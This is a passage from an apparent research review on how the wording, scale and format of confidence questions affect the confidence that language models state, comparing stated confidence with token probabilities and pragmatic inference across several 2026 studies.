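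Average robustness across four sets of short factual questions was 0.913, which means a typical standard deviation of about nine points. When the researchers kept the confidence question fixed and varied the instruction for producing the answer, for example by asking for "minimal words", robustness was 0.986, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the lowest possible score is 0.5, not 0. A model gets 0.5 if it replies "0%" to half the prompts and "100%" to the other half. One Mistral model did this on a trivia question about the element with the symbol Ti. It gave the same answer after each of ten differently worded instructions, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

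A model that always writes "95%" has a robustness of 1, so a model can also score well when its stated confidence doesn't depend on its answer. There is some sign of this in results from Xia and colleagues, who sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them by meaning. Stated confidence differed by only three to eight points more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases.

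The lower score, 0.913, combines the effects of changing the key word, changing the scale and switching to phrases, so the gap between it and 0.986 doesn't show how much the key word matters. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, uses a scale from 0 to 10 and calls the number "confidence" in its second sentence, so it changes the scale along with the word. Only the "probability" and "confidence" prompts can be compared on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and the score doesn't isolate that comparison. The higher score was also easier to reach, because the model was asked the same confidence question about the same answer each time.

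Xia and colleagues compared the prompts in pairs by correlating the confidence that a model stated under each. The correlation was higher between two number prompts than between a number prompt and a phrase prompt. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones, especially with the lettered options.

Even a very high correlation would show only that a model's numbers put its answers in much the same order under two prompts. The numbers could still differ, because adding a constant to every number from one prompt leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose that a model asked for a "probability" states 60% for half of its answers and 80% for the rest, and is right exactly that often. Asked for its "confidence", it states 75% and 95%. The correlation is 1, but the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.15. Anyone who used only the answers with a stated number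 of at least 75% would accept half of them under the first wording and all of them under the second. The robustness score, which is 0.925 here, does reflect the shift.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same, as in the worked example based on the cap study. A correlation would reveal that, so a researcher comparing key words needs both the correlation and the averages. To tell which word leads to better calibration, the researcher also has to know which answers were right.

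### The scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on academic subjects, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model answered and then rated its confidence as a whole number. On the standard scale, the prompt explained that 0 meant "no confidence at all" and 100 meant "absolute certainty". The ratings clustered on very few numbers:

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers with that rating | Share of those answers that were right | Share of answers with the three most common ratings |
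|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and 89% to 97% of their ratings were multiples of five. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of five. The most common rating was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, compared with 78% of all its answers.

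Dai and Wang wanted to know whether a different scale would help models separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They measured this with meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which psychologists use to study how well people can judge their own performance. The idea is to ignore how high someone's confidence runs in general and look only at how different it is for right and wrong answers. Dai and Wang give this formula:

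meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right answers that got high confidence, and F is the share of wrong answers that did. They counted confidence as high above 90% of the way up the scale, and repeated the analysis with 95%. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that gives high confidence to 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a meta-d′ of about 1. So does a more cautious model that gives it to 50% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones. If right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often, meta-d′ is 0. (Psychologists normally estimate it by fitting a fuller model of how the respondent decides.)

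With a seventh model added, the average meta-d′ was as follows:

| Scale | Average meta-d′ |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 |

Every model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale, and the models' accuracy on the questions hardly changed. But the gain is small. If 20% of wrong answers get high confidence, 75% of right answers do at a meta-d′ of 1.51, and 77% do at 1.59.

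A scale from 0 to 20 takes away the numbers a model habitually uses on the standard scale. The improvement can't come from a finer scale, because a model that uses only multiples of five on the standard scale already has 21 numbers to choose from, as many as the 0 to 20 scale offers. On the academic questions, GPT-5.2's ratings were as varied as if it had used about three numbers equally often on the standard scale and about seven on the 0 to 20 scale.

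The shorter scale also seemed to improve calibration. The average expected calibration error of the six main models fell from about 0.13 to 0.10, but most of that drop may come from how Dai and Wang drew the bins. When they redrew the bins for two models so that each bin held the same number of answers, the shorter scale lowered GPT-5.2's error on the academic questions only from 0.051 to 0.048, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.078 to 0.075.

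The measures of separation also call for some caution, because the figures for Gemini are inconsistent. Dai and Wang report a 0.79 chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. But Gemini rated two thirds of its answers 100, and it was right about as often on those as on the rest. Even if it had rated every right answer among the rest above every wrong one, the chance could not have been much above 0.6. A scale from 0 to 20 is worth trying because it takes no extra work, but these results are weak evidence that it will help much.

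### Scales that start at 60 or end at 38

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping the top at 100. Starting at 20 made no significant difference. When the scale started at 60, so that 60 meant no confidence, the ratings stayed near the top and meta-d′ fell for all six models, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the standard scale but only about 3 on the shorter one. They would have covered 5 if they had shrunk in proportion to the scale.

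Part of the fall in meta-d′ could come from the cutoff for high confidence. A rating of 95 is above the lower cutoff on the standard scale, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it is only 87.5% of the way up, which is below both cutoffs. Under the lower cutoff, a model that kept writing "95" out of habit would therefore move from high confidence to low without changing its behavior. That is still a failure for someone using the ratings, because the model hasn't adjusted to the new scale.

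The Germans who rated their success in life also gave different answers when the numbers changed, but they seem to have used the numbers to work out what the end labels meant. The models' ratings look more like a failure to take the labels into account. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of ratings were still multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are. Between 9% and 21% of ratings were clearly outside the scale, and a respondent trying to infer what the questioner wants has no reason to give such ratings. Even changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly lowered meta-d′ for every model.

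The models used the labels to some extent. When Dai and Wang reversed them for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest no confidence, a version of meta-d′ adjusted for the difficulty of the questions fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If the model had kept writing its usual high numbers, its confidence ratings would have been useless or misleading. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the reversed scale, choosing from a few familiar numbers near the end that meant certainty.

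Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often particular numbers appear in models' training text. This is plausible, but they didn't count the numbers in any of that text. As evidence, they report that two of the models gave multiples of five most of the token probability before writing a rating. Models choose what to write from those probabilities, so this is close to restating the result. People round too, and a person might write "35" on a scale from 3 to 38, so rounding alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Frequent ratings outside the scale are harder to explain as ordinary rounding.

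### Numbers or categories

Offering phrases instead of numbers avoids the round-number problem, but researchers then have to convert the phrases to compare them with numbers. Xia and colleagues count "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that writes "100%" in one format and picks the strongest phrase in the other will appear five points less confident in the second. Some of the inconsistency they measured could come from the conversion table rather than the models.

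In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) compared the two formats without converting anything. They were studying whether models write sound code for predicting risk. In one task, the code had to predict which children would be reported again to a child-welfare hotline, to help staff decide which reports to investigate. Investigated families received services, which may have prevented further reports, so code that learns from all past cases can underestimate the risk a child would face without an investigation. One remedy is to learn only from cases that staff did not investigate.

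After a model had written its code, the researchers asked which cases it had used and how confident it was that this choice avoided the distortion. One version of the question asked for a percentage, and told the model to write "N/A" instead if its code made no attempt to avoid the problem. The other version offered five options: four levels from "Very confident" to "Not at all confident", and "N/A". Both versions followed the same conversation about the same code. Six models produced 1,260 pairs of answers:

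| Reply to the percentage question | Chose a category | Chose a category and "N/A" | Chose "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a percentage | 832 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrote "N/A" | 331 | 36 | 57 |

Models wrote "N/A" 424 times when the alternative was a percentage, and in 331 of those cases they gave a level of confidence when offered categories instead. They gave a percentage but wrote "N/A" when offered categories only four times.

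When asked for a percentage, models used "N/A" fairly accurately. They wrote it for 306 of the 410 pieces of code that failed to deal with the problem and for 104 of the 830 that dealt with it. (Twenty had no score.) A researcher who dropped every "N/A" and averaged the rest would therefore average different sets of code in the two formats, and the set with categories would include many more cases where the question didn't apply.

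Zhang and Coston point out that the two questions differed in wording as well as in their options, so the result can't be attributed to the use of numbers rather than categories. The percentage question explained "N/A" in a separate sentence, while the other question listed it as the last option. "Not at all confident" may also have seemed close enough to "N/A" to replace it, which would explain why 36 replies included both. A question that listed percentage bands, with "N/A" last, would help separate these explanations.

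Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found a loosely similar pattern in people, who gave a surplus of "50%" answers only when they had to supply their own number. In both cases, respondents gave more ordinary-looking answers when they had a list of options. They might take a list as a sign that the questioner expects one of the main options, or they might just find those options easier to produce. An ordinary-looking answer does not mean that the respondent has a definite level of confidence to report.

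### One value or several

A model that reports 95% confidence in almost everything has little room to raise that number when it is given new information. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking for several estimates at once would help, using 15 configurations, each a combination of model, settings and access method.

Each item had a short description of a scene and a statement that might be true of it. The model estimated the statement's probability first from the description alone and then, in separate conversations, with one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Wet ground and open umbrellas, for example, suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The direct prompt asked for one probability, while the other prompt asked for five estimates, each "with a weight for how likely you think that estimate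 is", and Jhang took their weighted average.

Suppose a model lists 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The weighted average is

0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 84.5%

A model that would have written "95%" on its own can thus end up well below that, even when 95% is still its top estimate.

Jhang counted answers as extreme if they were at or below 5%, or at or above 95%. Responsiveness was the average number of points by which the probability moved in the expected direction. This equals half the gap between the answers after the two kinds of extra sentence, so a model that says 85% after the supporting sentence and 45% after the undermining one has a responsiveness of 20 points. Results for six of the configurations were:

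| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Responsiveness, one estimate | Responsiveness, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14% | 4% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 39% | 23% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

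Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Changes in responsiveness ranged from a 13.7-point loss for OLMo-2 to a 0.5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though that gain was too small to distinguish from no change. Small models tended to lose more responsiveness, although one with 4 billion parameters lost only 5.2 points.

Lower responsiveness may not be worse, because the items specify which way an estimate should move but not how far. A model that moved 20 points may have been overreacting. The direction of the individual moves is more informative. When OLMo-2 gave one estimate, its answer stayed exactly the same after 29% of the extra sentences. When five estimates were averaged, this almost never happened, but the share of moves in the wrong direction rose from about 17% to about 40%. Averaging reveals small changes that rounding hides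 in a single answer, including changes that are only noise.

Averaging explains some of the loss. In 14 of the 15 configurations, models were most responsive when Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, less responsive with the weighted average, and least responsive with a plain average of all five estimates. For gpt-oss-120b, the highest-weighted estimate was 1.7 points more responsive than the direct answer, while the plain average was 5.9 points less responsive. OLMo-2 was the exception. Its highest-weighted estimate lost 14.5 points, and less than a third of the time, its weights added up to roughly 1, so it seems to have had trouble with the task. Jhang thought of these comparisons only after seeing the main results.

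Asking a model for five estimates, like asking people to fill in bins, produces answers that are less concentrated at one value. But both formats may create some of that spread themselves. Hu and Simmons suspected that people put points in some bins because the form seemed to require it, and a model that has only one estimate still has to write five. Jhang's prompt didn't require the five to be different, but asking for five estimates fairly strongly suggests that they should be.

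If the spread of the five estimates reflects real uncertainty, it should shrink when the model learns something relevant, and shrink less when the source is doubtful. Jhang could check this because half of the extra sentences began "Someone said that", and the rest presented the information as something the model had learned. In GPT-6.1-sol, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the spread narrowed by 10% to 18% after a plain statement. It was 6% to 11% wider when the same statement began with "Someone said that". The differences were less than two points, and Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 didn't show this pattern.

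The single estimates also responded to hearsay. The phrase "Someone said that" reduced the average movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. People discount information from sources they don't trust, so this resembles human behavior more than the rounding does. But where Jhang reports the direction of individual moves, hearsay also made moves in the wrong direction more common, which simple discounting wouldn't cause.

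Other prompts may reduce extreme answers with fewer drawbacks. Jhang tried several on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, using 30 scenes. When the models wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before giving one probability, extreme answers fell from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking for five estimates without weights reduced responsiveness less than asking for them with weights, but it also cut the spread of the estimates by more than half, from 15 points to 7 and from 22 to 8. Asking for weights therefore affects which estimates the model writes, as well as how much each one counts.

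Some of these differences are no larger than those from repeating the same prompt. When Jhang repeated the direct prompt word for word, Qwen3-8B's second answer differed from its first by 9.6 points on average, OLMo-2's by 7.7 and GPT-6.1-sol's by 2.3. For the smaller models, a gap of several points between two wordings of a single question is therefore no evidence that the wording mattered.

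## Comparing what a model says with its token probabilities

Suppose a model reports that it is 90% sure of an answer when asked for a "probability", and 75% sure when asked how "sure" it is. The wording may have changed the model's belief about the answer, or only the number it reported. With some models, a researcher can also look up the probability that the model gave to the answer itself. If that is 88% under both prompts, the wording changed the reported number but perhaps not the belief.

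The wording of a confidence question can't affect the probability of an answer the model has already written. If the question comes after the answer, the researcher will find the same 88% under every wording, even if one of them led the model to reassess its answer. The comparison is informative only if the model reads the question before answering, or if the researcher has it judge the answer again afterwards, as in P(True).

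### A contest with no settled winner

Researchers first compared the two measures for calibration. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that token probabilities from large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in models trained on human feedback. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high, possibly because models imitate how people talk, and that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide. Which measure is better calibrated has since turned out to depend on the prompt used to obtain the token probability. Many current models also reason at length before answering, which makes the probability of the final answer less informative. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine whether the two measures reflect the same thing.

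### Why token probabilities are not a fixed standard

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probability of answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average token probability was 15% after a bare question and 73% after Tian's "best guess" prompt, which had produced the answers. The bare question made the model look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the longer prompt made it look overconfident in all 20.

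The prompt also changed how the token probabilities ranked the answers. Kim and Kang measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the longer prompt, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. A researcher could therefore have found either measure better, depending on the prompt. The better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

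Most of this change in order came from telling the model to give only a short answer, not from asking about confidence. A chat model that reads a bare question will probably begin with a full sentence or a word like "Sure", so a one-word answer is unlikely to come first. When the models chose among lettered options, where even the bare prompt asked for just a letter, the measure with the highest AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that researchers should read token probabilities under the prompt they use. Their results are also a good reason to prefer lettered options in experiments on wording.

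Free-form answers have the further problem of paraphrase. In the earlier example, a model gave 50%, 30% and 15% to three ways of saying "Paris". Suppose the last 5% goes to "Lyon". One remedy is semantic entropy, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used for free-form questions. It adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing and then measures how spread out the meanings are. In its simplest form,

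entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each meaning and 0 is complete certainty. Treating the four replies as different answers gives an entropy of 1.14, while treating them as two meanings gives 0.20. The method depends on a second model to decide which replies mean the same, and on having sampled enough replies to begin with.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also changes token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but the expected calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format, which separates user and assistant turns, raised the error to 0.22. So if the gap between stated confidence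 and token probability grows from one version of a model to another, the cause may be a change in the token probability.

Post-trained models also tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, which makes real changes easy to miss. Comparing odds instead of percentages helps to reveal them. In odds, a fall from 99% to 97% is about as large as a fall from 75% to 50%. Both are roughly threefold drops, the first from 99:1 to about 32:1 and the second from 3:1 to 1:1.

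The comparison is even harder for reasoning models, which have usually reached an answer before they write it out, so much of their uncertainty lies in the reasoning and not in the answer's tokens. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that in models that answered directly, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. For some commercial models, the comparison can't be made because token probabilities are unavailable. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had none for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

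### "Your answer" or the user's

P(True) avoids the problem of paraphrase, but it still depends on how the question is worded. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options filled in as the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the model's turn, and the user then asked about "your answer". In the other, the user supplied both the question and the option, and asked about "the answer". The researchers repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

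| Measure | Average of six open models | Lowest and highest | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 and 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 and 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Category, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 and 46.1 | 22.2 |

Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total was about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared in the model's own turn, and about 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Models were too confident in both cases, and more so when the answer seemed to be theirs.

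Some of this extra confidence may be reasonable, though. These six models choose the right option 73% of the time on average. Suppose a model treated every option that appeared in its own turn as its real choice, and based its confidence only on how often its choices are right. It would give each of the four options 73%, for a total of 292%. Its mistake would be treating all four options as its own choices, when the researchers had written at least three of them into its turn.

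The free-form tests are better evidence of overconfidence because the model judged one answer instead of four competing ones. Average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the model's own turn, and calibration error was 0.06 to 0.18 higher, depending on the measure and the question set.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, because this improves calibration. In the multiple-choice test, that improvement is weak evidence that the framing helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only a quarter of the options were right, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. For percentages and categories, the calibration error fell by nearly as much as average confidence, as one would expect if the new framing simply lowered the numbers.

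The experiments also do not show that using "your" rather than "the" matters. The two versions differed in that wording, in whose turn contained the answer, and in the opening instruction, and no version changed only one of these. The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it would have written something else if it had been unsure. In Grice's terms, someone who asserts an answer implies that they have adequate evidence for it, and a model could infer the same about its own earlier turn. A tendency to please the user would instead have raised the model's confidence in the user's answers.

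P(True) rose along with the stated numbers, but a token-based measure doesn't necessarily show what a model believes. The model's belief may have changed, if having written an answer counts as evidence that it is correct. A model that had only learned to stand by its own statements could also produce the same rise, because P(True) measures how likely the model is to answer "True".

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

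Zhang and colleagues varied the text that came before each question. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered eight sets of questions with fixed options and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Some prompts began with praise ("Your last answer was perfect"), some with criticism of earlier answers, and some with nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another version included an instruction to make the rating reflect the model's internal probabilities.

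| Added text | Average rating | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense all raised the ratings slightly and weakened their link to the token probabilities. The instruction to match internal probabilities did not significantly change the ratings or that link.

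Implicature is an unlikely cause. Being told that your last answers were all wrong is a reason to be less sure of the next one, while a nonsensical story about a toaster is no reason to be more or less sure. Yet criticism and nonsense had nearly the same effect, so these models may just give higher ratings when extra text comes before the question.

The weaker correlation is harder to interpret. Ratings clustered near the top of the scale vary less, which can weaken their correlation with anything else, and Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere in their data that a narrower spread of ratings went with a weaker correlation. The added remarks may also have changed the token probabilities as well as the ratings, but Zhang and colleagues give no average token probability for the prompts with those remarks.

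They checked whether asking for confidence affects the answer. In post-trained models, the average token probability of the chosen option was 88.1% without a request for confidence and 87.5% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In models without post-training, the request lowered the average by two to five percentage points, depending on the prompt. Accuracy stayed the same in both groups. Kim and Kang saw very large shifts, but theirs were also much smaller when models chose from fixed options, as the models here did. Even where the average barely changed, the probability could have risen on some questions and fallen on others.

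Even without any added text, the two measures agree poorly on individual questions. Across all settings with fixed options, their average correlation was 0.135, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A gap between them on a single question is therefore normal and doesn't show that the wording has distorted either one. To study the effect of wording, researchers have to look at how each measure changes when the wording changes.

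### Where the stated number comes from

Evidence from inside models suggests that stated confidence is not a reading of the token probabilities distorted by the wording, which makes those changes harder to interpret. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's internal values at the point where it computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer. The alterations had no effect on the confidence it later stated. The values that did affect stated confidence appeared only after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to assess how well the question and answer fit together rather than look up how probable the answer was.

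In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models for the components that raise stated confidence.

1. Have the model answer a factual question and then state its confidence from 0 to 99. Keep cases where it is wrong but confident.
2. Replace its answer in the conversation with the right one, leaving everything else the same.
3. Measure how much less the model now leans towards high numbers. The lean is the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30.
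4. Work out which components' outputs account for the drop.

A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of it. Damping the ten most important ones cut Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error on one question set from 0.49 to 0.11.

The components respond to which answer is in the conversation, and hardly at all to whether it is right. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", but the right answer is "politician". Across the cases the researchers selected, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered the lean by 8.5. Plausible wrong answers, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and absurd ones, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. All the replacements were in the model's own turn, so presenting an answer as the model's own wasn't enough to make the model as confident in it as in the answer it had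 actually written.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the search for Qwen2.5-3B with three other confidence questions:

| Confidence question | Shared with the original's top 5 | Shared with the original's top 10 | Drop in lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 4 | 8 | 10.6 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3 | 7 | 3.8 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 4 | 6 | 3.4 |

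The original question gave a drop of 7.1. The model has one feed-forward block in each of its 36 layers, and nearly all its important components are feed-forward blocks. Two random sets of five blocks would share fewer than one on average, so an overlap of three or four is well above chance. "Certain", "sure" and "likely" thus seem to depend on many of the same components, though the size of the drop varied threefold. That would fit a wording effect on the report, because these components act late, as the model writes the number, and overlap little with those that retrieve the answer. But this was one model with 3 billion parameters and one set of questions, and wording could also act earlier and affect what reaches these components.

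Stated confidence may track something other than token probabilities. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the models that answered directly, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance.

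Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. If so, wording could change this readiness without changing how much evidence the model has for the answer. However, the model states its confidence and decides whether to stand by its answer after it has answered, so the two judgments could agree because of a shared bias, such as one toward familiar phrases.

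Token probabilities don't fully capture a model's belief either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. They describe both as partial readings of a richer internal state. A question's wording might therefore change a part of that state that token probabilities don't reflect.

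### One question, two wordings, two measures

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether Charles Darwin was born (A) before 1800 or (B) after 1800. One prompt asks for a letter and "the probability that it is correct", and the other asks for a letter and "how sure you are". Both prompts make the confidence request before the model answers. The researcher runs each prompt many times, averages the stated confidence, and records the probabilities of "A", "B" and any other text at the point where the answer begins. Because the researcher records probabilities for both letters, it doesn't matter which prompt produced the answer. It does matter with free-form answers, since Kim and Kang found that answers produced by a prompt had a higher probability under that prompt than answers from elsewhere.

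The first row shows the result for "probability". The others are four possible results for "how sure".

| Result | Stated confidence | "B" | "A" | Other text | B's share of the two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probability" | 90% | 88% | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| "How sure": changed report | 75% | 87% | 11% | 2% | 89% |
| "How sure": changed belief | 75% | 72% | 26% | 2% | 73% |
| "How sure": changed format | 90% | 72% | 8% | 20% | 90% |
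| "How sure": noise | 86% | 86% | 12% | 2% | 88% |

In the "changed report" row, stated confidence falls by 15 points while the token probability of B stays the same. This would happen if "sure" only made the model state its confidence more cautiously. The model's confidence in B could also have changed after it wrote the letter, and the letter's probability wouldn't reflect that.

In the "changed belief" row, probability has moved from B to A, so the model would now choose A more often. The word "sure" may have led the model to use different evidence, as it seemed to do for the people who judged whether Tom had worn a cap. But the wording could also change stated confidence and token probabilities for separate reasons. A real change of belief is more likely if, across many questions, stated confidence falls most where the probability of the answer the model had favoured (B in this example)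 falls most.

The "changed format" row has the same 72% for B, but the missing probability has gone to other text, such as "Sure, the answer is B". B is still nine times as likely as A. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "B" would mistake this change in format for a change in belief.

A researcher can recognise the "noise" row only by running a control, which repeats the "probability" prompt with a harmless change, such as an extra line break, to see how far both measures move. If they move by about four points, noise is enough to explain the difference between "probability" and "how sure". The measures can move much more than that in small models, as Jhang's repeated prompts showed.

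In a fifth possible result, B's share falls to 73% but stated confidence stays at 90%. Models state only a few different confidence levels, so a model's belief could change quite a lot before its stated confidence does.

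## How to test a wording effect and find its cause

According to the pragmatic account, respondents use the phrasing of a question to infer what the questioner wants. People do this routinely, but it is less clear that language models do. A researcher who suspects that an implicature explains a model's answers should first test whether models can recognize implicatures.

### How well models recognize implied meaning

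In early tests, models were poor at working out what a remark implied. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) gave them two answers to choose from and found that most kinds of model did much worse than people. The exception was models fine-tuned on instructions that treated each training example as a new task.

Newer models do much better, but they tend to overdo it. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question fixed and changed the situation around it. When a timid guest asks a host beside an open, drafty window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably means "Please close the window." Models had to pick this reading from five options. Each of the other four would suit the same question in a different situation. GPT-4o, which had helped write the items, chose the same reading as most people 82% of the time.

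On 400 harder items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67% with a basic prompt, while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose some of those items because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap overstates how far behind the models are. The kind of mistake is more informative than the size of the gap. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." If models interpret confidence questions in the same way, they might treat them as demands for precision when people would not.

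In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave the same 36 items to 20 people and two small models. People were right 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 81%. Both models did perfectly on numbers, where "I'm taking five courses" implies exactly five. They did worst on roundabout phrasing such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which was meant to imply that she hadn't painted it. Only 21 items had an implied meaning. GPT-4o-mini got 17 of those right and Gemini 14, a difference of three items. The models' prompt explained what an implicature is, which confidence questions don't do.

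In *Expectations in implicatures*, the closest study to the subject of question wording, Ginige Batlle and Rohde changed the question that came before a remark. If Jeanne asks "Toby's house is tiny, right?" and Manu answers "It's small", he seems to be avoiding the word "tiny". If she asks "Have you been to Toby's house?", the same answer gives less of that impression. The question affected how both 35 people and ChatGPT 5.2 interpreted such remarks. For people, the effect was about as large with familiar pairs of words like "small" and "tiny" as with oddly worded remarks, such as describing a haircut as the work of "electric-powered cutting implements". For ChatGPT, the effect was large with oddly worded remarks but much smaller with familiar pairs.

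Models have the most trouble with real conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 on 271 items. In dialogues written for research, people recognized 91% of the implicatures and the best model 81%. In transcripts of telephone calls, people recognized 78% and the best model 60%, and every model but one did worse than chance.

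### Why recognizing an implicature isn't enough

A model can get these items right without inferring anything from the remark. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the remark and its context, two models still scored 100% on items about "some" and "all". In one such item, the model must judge whether "Some places nail them for tax" implies "Not all places nail them for tax". A model that treats "not all" as true of nearly everything will answer yes without using the first sentence.

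Even a model that does use the remark may not reason as Grice described. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) split the interpretation of implicatures into steps and had language models carry out some of them. The combined systems were often highly accurate, but not every step worked well. The models were good at proposing things a speaker might have said or meant, but worse at judging these by the formal measures that theories of implicature use.

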